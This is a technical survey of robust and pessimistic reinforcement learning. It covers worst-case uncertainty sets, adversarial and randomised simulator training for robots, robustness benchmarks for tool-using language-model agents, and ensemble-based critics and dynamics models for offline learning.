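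Suppose the parcel robot is at a junction with two routes, either of which ends the trip. The long way round always earns 7. The short passage earns 10 if the robot gets through and 0 if it gets stuck. In 20 test drives it got through 16 times, so the estimated value of the short passage is 8, and a planner that uses averages takes it. But a 95% confidence interval for the chance of getting through runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the worst-case value is 6.2 and a robust planner takes the long way. After 200 drives with the same success rate, the lower limit would rise to about 0.745 and the worst-case value to 7.45, so both planners would choose the short passage.

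### Why the worst case must split by state

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst-case transition probabilities separately for every state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning it is a product of independent sets. An *(s,a)-rectangular* set has one factor for each state and action. An *s-rectangular* set has one for each state, so the uncertainties about different actions in the same state can be linked. In the s-rectangular case, the best policy may have to be randomized.

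Real uncertainties are often linked across states. Suppose the robot carries a parcel of unknown mass. The robot loses 4 points on a ramp if the parcel is heavy, and 4 points on a bumpy stretch if the parcel is light, because a light parcel bounces. The parcel is either heavy or light for the whole route, so the robot loses 4 points in total. A rectangular set also includes the impossible case where the parcel is heavy on the ramp and light on the bumps, and the robot loses 8 points.

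Designers accept this extra pessimism because it keeps the problem tractable. With a rectangular set, a planner can find the worst case on the bumps without knowing what Nature chose on the ramp. Without one, even evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. In the proof Grand-Clément presents, only one state gives a reward, so Nature's worst choice is the one that keeps the agent away from it longest. Deciding whether Nature can reach the theoretical limit on this delay amounts to finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, a classic hard problem.

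The set should also be convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément shows why with a set of two worlds. In one, action 1 leads to a state with a reward and action 2 to a state without one. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit. A policy with memory can toss a coin once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy earns 2.37 and the second 4.29. The Bellman equation depends only on the current state, so solving it doesn't find the better policy. Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that robust problems in general may require such memory.

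There seems to be no easy way to keep the recursion without the extra pessimism. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2024) studied which other uncertainty sets work with Bellman-style recursion and concluded that they do not lead to genuinely different assessments of policies.

### EPOpt and the worst tenth of simulators

A walking robot has continuous states, so no table can list all its transitions. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) keeps the idea of a set of plausible worlds but samples from it. The samples form an ensemble of physics simulators with different values for quantities such as mass and friction.

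In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators from a probability distribution over these quantities and runs the current policy once in each. It keeps only the runs whose returns fall in the lowest fraction $\epsilon$ and updates the policy on those alone. This approximately maximises the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R\le Q_\epsilon\big],$$

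where $Q_\epsilon$ is the return that a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases fall below. If a policy scores 20, 60 and 80 in three of ten simulators and 100 in the other seven, its average is 86, its worst case is 20 and its CVaR at $\epsilon=0.2$ is 40. Setting $\epsilon=1$ gives the plain average, and very small values approach the strict worst case.

Small values of $\epsilon$ made learning unstable at the start, probably because a policy that learns only from its poor runs has little chance to discover good ones. When comparing values of $\epsilon$, Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all runs for the first 100 rounds and on the worst fraction for the next 100.

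The main test was a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. Its torso mass ranged from 3 to 9, averaging 6, and friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied. With a policy trained on a single torso mass, the robot fell over when the mass changed even slightly. The table gives returns over a grid of test conditions.

| Training runs used | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
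|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| Ensemble, all runs | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Ensemble, worst half | 3122 | 1196 | 984 |
| Ensemble, worst tenth | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Ensemble, worst twentieth | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

The whole gain in the mean came from varying the simulator. Training on the worst tenth of runs then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improved much less, so some conditions remained hard for every policy. Training on the worst half of runs did slightly worse than training on all runs on every measure in the table, so a mild focus on bad cases did not help here.

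The algorithm runs the policy only once in each simulator, so a low return may come from difficult physics or an unlucky start. Training on the worst runs therefore guards against some aleatoric uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the physics.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested the policy on a kind of variation that the training ensemble left out. They fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though less well than when mass had varied in training.

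The second half of the method updates the ensemble with data from the target robot. After each episode, it reweights candidate simulator settings by Bayes' rule, favouring those that make the recorded motion likely. It then fits a new distribution to the weighted candidates, and the policy trains again on simulators drawn from it. In one test, the target's mass and friction were far from the initial distribution. After five episodes, the policy could hop for a whole episode without falling, and after 11 it performed well. An ordinary algorithm starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

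The target in that test was another simulator with the same adjustable settings, so one member of the family matched it exactly. A real robot may not match any of them. The update also requires much more computation as the number of uncertain quantities grows, and its standard form works poorly if the initial distribution gives the true settings a very low probability.

### Disturbance forces and random physics

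EPOpt requires a list of the quantities whose real values may differ from the simulator's. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible to list them all and represented every mismatch as an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. In their method, RARL, a second network, the *adversary*, chooses the forces and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two networks train in turn, each against a fixed copy of the other.

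The limit on the adversary's force plays the same role as $\epsilon$ in EPOpt. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit makes the robot practise on worse cases. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random seeds on each of five simulated tasks. On four of the tasks, RARL had a higher average return than the same algorithm without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed the robot during the test. The fifth task, balancing a pole, was easy for both methods.

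Later work found weaknesses in the two-player setup. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that the setup can fail to converge even on simple linear problems. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) objected that RARL still maximises expected reward, so a rare catastrophe has only a small effect on the average being maximised. Their version, for a self-driving controller, trains the driver to avoid high variance across an ensemble of value estimates and the adversary to seek it.

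*Domain randomisation* is simpler. It draws new physical settings for each training episode and maximises the average return, as EPOpt does with $\epsilon=1$. In its best-known early success, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*) trained a policy only in simulation, and it then solved the cube with a real robot hand. Their algorithm generated ever harder variations automatically, so nobody had to fix the range of settings in advance. The policy also had a memory and showed signs of adapting to its surroundings. Memory gives it the same advantage as in Grand-Clément's two worlds, because a few movements of the hand can reveal which physics applies.

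### Pessimism on real robots

Domain randomisation, which became the standard way to move policies from simulators to robots, trains a policy for its average performance across varied simulators. This average can hide dangerous cases. For example, if a robot must keep its expected number of collisions below a limit, a policy can meet the limit on average but exceed it in some simulators, because low collision counts in others offset the high ones.

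As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a charge for uncertainty. At each step, they pass the current state and action to $n$ simulators with different settings and measure the disagreement $v(s,a)$ among the predicted next states. Training then uses the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. They prove that the real cost exceeds the average simulated cost by at most an amount proportional to the distance between simulated and real physics. If the added charge is larger than that amount, the policy will stay within budget on the real robot. Nobody can check this condition without real data, and an error that all the simulators share adds nothing to $v$.

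In tests by As and colleagues on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials), SPiDR stayed within its cost budget on both machines. Plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. It also did worse at the car's task because it often overshot the target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the quadruped, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward in the move from simulation. SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, an earlier robust method run with default settings, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. In further simulated tests, eight simulators were enough for SPiDR to stay within budget and added little to the training time.

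The broadest comparison is more favourable to averaging. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and six standard ones under 220 simulated disturbances, with scores scaled so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns. The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. Domain randomisation did best when the physics changed or commands arrived late. Methods did not reliably do best against the type of disturbance they were designed for. Under several disturbances at once, even the strongest methods scored less than half of what they scored under none.

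Domain randomisation, which optimises average performance across simulators, did badly when the controller also had to stay within safety limits. On a simulated arm that opens a drawer, it matched SPiDR's task performance of 99.6%, but none of its episodes stayed within the limits on joint movement, compared with 84% of SPiDR's. A high average reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe to run on hardware.

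### Caution and the choice of set

Worst-case training is open to the objection that it is too cautious and that its result depends on a somewhat arbitrary uncertainty set. Including ice in the set may produce a robot that creeps along dry corridors, but leaving it out gives no assurance about how the robot will perform on ice. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) similarly criticizes RARL and its successors for assuming that someone has already tuned the set to suit deployment. It proposes a method meant to work even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

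Softer risk measures avoid much of the excess caution. EPOpt doubled the 10th percentile of return while losing only 5% of the mean, and SPiDR's caution improved the race car's performance. However, CVaR requires the designer to choose a probability distribution over simulators and a value for $\epsilon$, whereas a plain set requires neither. Domain randomisation also requires a distribution, because its average depends on how often each condition appears in training.

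Fitting the set to data makes it less arbitrary, but only for conditions the robot has met. In the junction example, 180 more drives changed the robust choice. For a wet floor the robot has never driven on, the interval for the chance of getting through runs from 0 to 1, so the robust choice is to avoid the floor. EPOpt's update can learn from less data because it assumes that a few physical quantities explain everything the robot does, but it can fail when that assumption is wrong.

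The right amount of caution also depends on how the robot will be used. A company with a thousand robots in different buildings may reasonably care about their average performance. But if a single robot works in one building with slippery floors, it may still do badly there even if its controller performs well on average across simulated buildings.

### Unreliable tools and vague users

Language-model agents that call software tools also train in a kind of simulator, where the tools behave predictably and another language model often plays the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users ranging from cooperative customers to vague and emotional ones. Several groups have applied domain randomisation to these agents.

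In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance, based on documented failures, to 199 tasks. Across 21 models, typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and temporary errors when a tool ran by about 30. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed tasks without runtime errors, to test whether robustness would transfer to those errors. Accuracy on disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same. The loss from runtime errors shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points. The model mainly gave up less often, which helps after a timeout but doesn't help it pick the right tool. Failures in which it made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures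 with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 460.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) increase the difficulty gradually, much as the Rubik's cube project did. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts with clean tasks, then makes some of the simulated users ambiguous or inconsistent and some tool results wrong or incomplete. It adds more noise once the success rates on clean and noisy runs are within 5 percentage points of each other. To determine which behaviour to reinforce, it compares noisy runs only with other noisy runs, so an agent isn't penalised for being given a harder run.

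They tested it on *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark with noise types drawn from logs of real interactions and an adversarial generator that makes them challenging. A 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 43.2% of retail tasks, compared with 37.7% for the same base algorithm without the noise, and its success rate on airline tasks rose from 39% to 46%. These gains are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than Zhou's result, because the training noise resembled the test noise. Performance on clean benchmarks also improved. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model trained with noisy instructions and tools, with large gains under noise and no loss on standard tests.

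Training against a different kind of disturbance did not help in *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which hid random sentences of a simulated user's replies from the agent. When each sentence was hidden with a probability of 0.4, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with clear users fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on a set of retail tasks. An agent trained with sentences hidden at the same rate scored 39.2% under that condition. Mixing clear and unclear users, or hiding more sentences as training went on, did not raise scores by more than the variation between runs. Neither did a prompt that made the agent ask for missing details five times as often.

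The hidden sentences contained information that the agent needed to complete the task, whereas NoisyAgent keeps every task solvable. Ordinary training also gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so a useful question gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task required and what was still missing, then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. A 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way with unclear users reached 76.8% on booking tasks with such users, compared with 72.0% under ordinary training.

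These language-model methods mostly train for average performance across disturbances, as domain randomisation does. The adversarial generator in *AgentNoiseBench* comes closer to a worst case, but the benchmark uses it for testing rather than training.

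## Learning from fixed data with an ensemble of pessimistic critics

The robust methods in the previous section train policies in a simulator. Often no simulator is available, and the only data are records of past behaviour, such as a robot fleet's logs or a hospital's treatment histories. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from such records without further trials. This is dangerous even when the records are accurate, because the policy picks whichever action its critic rates highest and so tends to pick actions the critic overrates.

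### The best-looking action

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, each worth 5, and the critic's estimate of each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 6.5, because the largest of ten standard normal draws has an expected value of 1.54. If the robot picks the action with the highest estimate, the critic overestimates that action's value by about 1.5 on average.

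Uneven data makes this worse. If one of the ten actions is rare in the data and its estimate has a standard deviation of 3, that action has the highest estimate about 31% of the time instead of 10%. When it does, its estimate is too high by more than 3 on average.

The error also spreads from state to state, because a Q-learning target contains the highest estimated value in the next state, including any overestimate. If a new overestimate of 1.54 arose at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the total would settle at $0.99\times1.54/(1-0.99)\approx152$.

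*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that inaccurate estimates can produce this bias whatever the source of the inaccuracy. Its remedy, double DQN, uses one network to select the action and another to evaluate it, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes as a partial fix. An agent that can still act can also try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than expected and reduce its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that reward.

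The effect is severe in practice. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) used D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks where random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100. One dataset records a simulated one-legged hopper controlled by a policy about a third as good as the expert. Imitating the recorded actions scored 54.1, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy against two critics, scored 0.8.

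Most earlier offline methods either kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour or, like CQL, lowered the estimated value of actions outside the data. An and colleagues objected that these methods discourage the policy from taking unrecorded actions even when the critic can predict their value well. They wanted a penalty that depended on the critic's uncertainty.

### From two critics to five hundred

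SAC already trains each critic towards the lower of two estimates. An and colleagues raised the number of critics from 2 to $N$ and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out a bonus that SAC gives for varied actions, every critic trains towards the same target,

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state $s'$. The policy in turn learns to maximise the lowest of the $N$ estimates.

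The minimum acts as a penalty on disagreement. If the critics' estimates are like draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j Q_j\Big]\approx m-c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_N=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The multiple $c_N$ grows very slowly:

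| Critics, $N$ | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple, $c_N$ | 0.60 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

*UNIQ* (2026), a later method with adjustable caution, gives the penalty's growth as roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of critics, so going from 10 critics to 500 less than doubles the penalty.

The number of critics therefore sets how cautious the policy is. Suppose the parcel robot's critics value a familiar route at 7 with a spread of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one at 10 with a spread of 2. With ten critics, the expected minimum is 6.2 for the familiar route and 6.9 for the unfamiliar one, so the robot takes the unfamiliar route. With fifty, the values are 5.9 and 5.5, so it takes the familiar route.

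To check that the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar actions, An and colleagues compared the gap between the average and lowest estimates for random and recorded actions. The gap was much larger for random actions throughout training, and the difference grew as they added critics. Across 18 datasets from three simulated robots, SAC-N had an average score of 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, 49.9 for imitation and 16.2 for SAC with its usual two critics.

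The number of critics behind these scores varied enormously. The last column shows EDAC, their more economical version.

| Task | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (halfcheetah) | 10 | 10 |
| Two-legged walker | 20, or 100 with expert data | 10 |
| One-legged hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 100 | 20 |
| Robot hand with hammer, door or ball | 100 | 50 |

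An and colleagues chose these settings after trying several for each task, and some datasets needed fewer critics. Choosing the number this way requires running the finished policy to see how well it works, which is possible in a simulator but not for a hospital that has only its records.

### Forcing the critics apart

The slow growth of $c_N$ does not by itself explain why the hopper needed hundreds of critics, because a designer can estimate the standard deviation from ten critics and subtract three times that estimate directly. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) does something similar with ten critics and an explicit pessimism coefficient of 0.5 on most tasks and 0 on the humanoid mazes.

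An and colleagues found a different cause, which is that the critics agreed too closely about how value changes near a recorded action. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of critic $j$'s estimate with respect to the action, meaning the direction in which its estimate rises fastest. If all critics agree at the recorded action $a$, their variance a small step $k$ away in direction $w$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big)\approx k^2\,w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}(g_j)\,w .$$

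Suppose an action consists of throttle and steering, and two critics have the gradients $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. They disagree about steering, but both predict that more throttle raises the value at the same rate. Their spread in the throttle direction is zero, so the policy can increase the throttle without penalty, even if both critics are wrong. Adding critics helps only if some of the new ones happen to disagree about throttle.

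*Ensemble-diversified actor-critic*, or EDAC, makes them disagree. It scales the gradients to unit length and adds to the critics' training loss the term

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle ,$$

which is large when gradients point the same way. The weight $\eta$ controls how hard it pushes them apart. Four critics whose gradients point towards more throttle, less throttle, left and right would have the same variance in every direction.

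On the hopper dataset where SAC scored 0.8, fifty critics scored 7.3 without this term and 101.6 with it. EDAC averaged 85.2 over the 18 datasets, about the same as SAC-N. SAC-N failed on the task of turning a pen with a robot hand, which had only 5,000 recorded transitions from human demonstrations. It scored 9.5 there, while EDAC scored 52.1. But the term hurt performance on hopper data from random actions, where raising $\eta$ from 0 to 1 cut the score from 25.3 to 6.7.

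An and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement between the values themselves. This either made the estimates explode or pushed them far too low, because it raised disagreement on recorded actions almost as much as on random ones. EDAC keeps the values at recorded actions tied to the data and varies only the slopes around them. The spread between its critics still depends on a weight that the designer picks, so there is little reason to trust the scale of that spread, even if it ranks actions correctly by uncertainty.

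### Shared targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards the same target, so the critics differ only in how they extrapolate from it. Bootstrapped DQN avoided this by giving each head its own target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared pessimistic targets can cause a worse problem by producing optimistic value estimates.

Their analysis covers critics that are extremely wide neural networks, for which the effect of training has an exact formula. Let $\delta$ be the random part of a critic's extrapolated values, which comes from its starting weights, and let the matrix $B$ describe how repeated updates carry values back from later states to earlier ones. When the ensemble subtracts one standard deviation, the penalties are

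$$\text{independent targets: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\delta)^2\big]},\qquad \text{shared targets: }B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]} .$$

With independent targets, each critic's errors propagate separately and the spread across the ensemble is computed afterwards, so the penalty can never be negative. With shared targets, the spread is computed first and then propagated through $B$. The penalty can then be negative, because raising a network's output at one point may lower it at another, which gives $B$ negative entries.

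Suppose the local spreads at two points are 1 and 4, and $B$ adds $-0.5$ times the second to the first. With shared targets, the penalty at the first point is $1-0.5\times4=-1$, which is a bonus for uncertainty. With independent targets and unrelated errors, the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+(0.5\times4)^2}\approx2.2$. The shared-target formula gave at least one action such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated small problems.

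Ghasemipour and colleagues built an algorithm, MSG, in which each critic has its own target,

$$y_i=r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a'),$$

and pessimism enters only when the policy learns to maximise the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They used multiples of 4 and 8. By the formula for $c_N$, the minimum would need roughly 19,000 critics to subtract even four standard deviations at once, though SAC-N also subtracts its penalty in every target, so its penalties accumulate along a path.

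The two designs performed very differently on a maze test, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross from one corner to the opposite one. The data contain runs along arbitrary paths, so the policy has to join pieces of different runs, and the only reward comes near the goal. In two versions of the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, the best earlier method. With four critics, MSG scored 46.8 and 58.2. Versions with shared targets failed completely with either number of critics, although their code differed from MSG's in only two lines.

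This is consistent with SAC-N's high scores, which came from easier data. On the running and hopping tasks, where the recorded behaviour is narrow, a shared minimum over four critics did about as well as MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance stayed stable. Separate targets still required tuning, and in most of the mazes MSG's best setting also included a CQL-style term that directly lowers the value of unrecorded actions.

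Shared targets remain common, but some researchers now limit what they infer from them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a critic with two heads to choose among treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The heads share targets, and their estimates tend to differ more where records are scarce. The paper treats this gap as a way to rank treatments by how far the critic is extrapolating, and rules out interpreting it as calibrated uncertainty or the probability that a treatment is safe.

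### The ensemble as an uncertainty set

Robust optimisation offers another way to read the minimum over critics. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the critics to define an uncertainty set of action values, where the robust Bellman equation used a set of transition probabilities. In a state with a finite list of actions, each critic supplies a vector with one value per action. The set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ contains every vector that the designer regards as plausible, and the target, again without the bonus for varied actions, is

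$$y=r+\gamma\min_{q\in\,\mathcal{U}(s')}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,q(a).$$

They call the method ERSAC and prove that it reduces to SAC-N when the set is a box, which allows each action's value to lie anywhere between its lowest and highest estimate. Other shapes give other degrees of caution. In the table, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the critics' vectors, and $\Upsilon$ is a radius. The times are for one round of training on a simulated lunar lander.

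| Set | Worst-case value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Box (SAC-N) | $\sum_a\pi(a)\min_jQ_j(a)$ | 0.35 |
| Convex hull (all mixtures of the critics) | $\min_j\sum_a\pi(a)Q_j(a)$ | 0.42 |
| Ellipsoid around 90% of the critics | $\pi^{\top}\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\Sigma\,\pi}$ | 0.56 |
| Ellipsoid from a single network | as above | 0.10 |

Suppose one critic values turning left at 10 and right at 4, and a second critic values left at 4 and right at 10. A policy that picks a turn by coin toss earns 7 on average according to either critic, so its worst-case value over the convex hull is 7. Its worst-case value over the box is 4, because the box also contains the case where both turns are worth 4, which neither critic predicts. Rectangular sets of transition probabilities cause the same excess pessimism.

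The box and the hull give identical values for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The choice matters only for policies that randomize over actions, because under a box, randomizing never protects against being wrong about one of them. Chenreddy and Delage observed a matching difference in training, where policies under the box became less random than those under the other sets and often settled on worse behaviour.

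The gains over SAC-N were largest with little data. With 1,000 recorded transitions, SAC-N scored 69 on the lunar lander, the convex hull 74 and the ellipsoid 97. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 98, 100 and 104. On a pole-balancing task, the gain with little data was only 3 points. An ellipsoid covering 90% of the critics did better on the smallest datasets than one covering all of them, probably because it excludes outliers. SAC-N always uses the lowest critic's value, even when that critic is an outlier.

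The fast version in the last row replaces the ensemble with an *epinet*, a form of epistemic neural network. The epinet adds a randomly indexed term to an ordinary value estimate, so each draw of the index yields a different value function. Part of that term is a fixed random network, as in the randomised priors of 2018. If the term is linear in the index, the mean and covariance can be calculated directly, without sampling. In tests on five Atari games, with three runs each, this version beat SAC-N in every game. It had the best score in two games and trailed the better of CQL and IQL by 2 to 5 points in the other three.

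ERSAC still has the problem of shared targets, because all its critics train towards the same worst-case value. Chenreddy and Delage warn that the critics can collapse into a single estimate without early stopping, a fixed prior or some similar measure. The uncertainty set would then shrink to a point, whatever its intended shape. ERSAC also requires a finite list of actions, so there are no results for it on the mazes where Ghasemipour and colleagues found the clearest failures.

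### Cheaper critics

Sixty-four separate networks cut MSG's training speed to about a ninth of that of a single critic. This is affordable for the small networks in these benchmarks, but not for the large ones that process images or language. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give all the critics one weight matrix $W$ per layer and let each critic $k$ rescale it with two small vectors of its own:

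$$W_k=W\circ(v_k s_k^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate critics need 655,360 weights, while this design needs 70,656, only 8% more than a single critic. The vectors start with random signs so that the critics differ from the outset.

The method took 17.8 seconds per round of training on the hopper, compared with 32.4 for CQL and 103 for PBRL, another ensemble method. It averaged 83.6 on 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 71.2 for EDAC. But Nguyen and colleagues limited EDAC to ten critics, a fifth of the number An and colleagues used on the hopper. In the 2021 results, EDAC with its tuned number of critics averaged 82.9 on the same datasets. That reduces the lead from 12.4 points to 0.7, so the rank-one design matches EDAC while using fewer computational resources.

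It is also very sensitive to the number of critics. On one walker dataset, it scored 92.9 with five critics and 112.8 with ten, but 0.2 with two and 0.4 with twenty. With two, the estimated values rose to about $3\times10^{11}$, and with twenty they fell to about $-2\times10^{12}$. SAC-N with twenty separate critics scored 116.7 on that dataset.

Ghasemipour and colleagues had already tested the same kind of rank-one ensemble in 2022, along with two other efficient designs, one of which used a shared trunk with separate heads. The rank-one ensemble did best of the three on the running and hopping tasks, but all three failed in the mazes for most settings, even with independent targets. Nguyen and colleagues used a shared minimum and did not test on mazes, so their results do not explain that failure.

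Other recent methods rely less on the ensemble. *UNIQ* notes that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two critics, can match or exceed EDAC. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that removing ReBRAC's second critic lowered performance on a large maze and an object-manipulation task. The paper's own method uses one critic and avoids the usual Q-learning target.

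## A quadruped trained inside a learned simulator

A critic trained on fixed data, however pessimistic, updates only at states in that data. A policy can instead practise inside a dynamics model trained on the same data, where it can reach states outside the data, including some where the model is badly wrong.

Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter introduced RWM-U, the uncertainty-aware Robotic World Model, in 2025. They trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a simulator that a neural network had learned from recorded data. To stop the policy from exploiting the network's mistakes, they subtracted the disagreement of a five-member ensemble from the reward.

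### Slow collisions and penalised rewards

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them first. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) wanted those collisions to happen at low speed. Their networks predicted the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned sequence of commands. They trained an ensemble on resampled data, with 50 networks in simulation and five on real robots. They also used dropout, which switches off random units so that each pass through a network gives a slightly different output.

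Let $f$ be the output before the logistic function $L$ turns it into a probability. The robot used the cautious estimate

$$\tilde P=L\big(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\big)$$

and planned to minimise a cost that included $\tilde P$ times the square of its speed. Suppose $f$ averages −2, which corresponds to a collision probability of 12%. With $\lambda=1$, a spread of 0.5 raises the estimate to 18%, and a spread of 3 raises it to 73%. In the second case the robot has a strong reason to slow down, because halving its speed cuts the collision cost to a quarter. Kahn and colleagues measured the spread before applying $L$ because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1 and would hide most of it.

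In simulation, a small drone collided at lower speeds during training when $\lambda$ was above zero, though it learned the task more slowly if $\lambda$ was too high. To check whether the uncertainty estimates caused the improvement, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but much worse at its task. On a real drone, the uncertainty term reduced collisions, especially fast ones, but also lowered final performance. In real-world tests with a model car, the term reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13% and left task performance about the same, but each version was run only twice.

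PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) extended the idea from collisions to the robot's whole next state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five networks on separate resamples of the data, each network predicting a mean and a noise variance for the next state. To evaluate a plan, PETS simulates many *particles*, or imagined copies of the robot. In one version, each particle uses one network for the whole run, because the true physics doesn't change between steps. On a simulated running task, PETS matched the final performance of SAC with an eighth of the data. It matched proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's runs, with 1/125 of the data.

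PETS keeps gathering data while it learns, so the robot eventually discovers where its model is wrong. An offline learner cannot do this. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore lowered the reward wherever the model might be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$.

The argument starts from an exact identity. At each step of an imagined run, the robot's next state in the model may have a different real value from its next state in the real world. The discounted sum of these differences along the run equals, on average, the gap between the imagined return and the real one. Suppose $u$ is everywhere at least as large as the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that distance into value. Then a policy's real return is at least as high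 as its penalised return in the model.

The weight this requires can be very large. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the version with the mildest assumptions gives $\lambda=99$. The NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, praised the theory but mentioned that the bound was loose.

Nobody can compute a $u$ that is guaranteed to satisfy the condition, so MOPO substituted the largest noise level predicted by any ensemble member. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried only this substitute, and that Lu and colleagues tested other ensemble-based measures in 2022.

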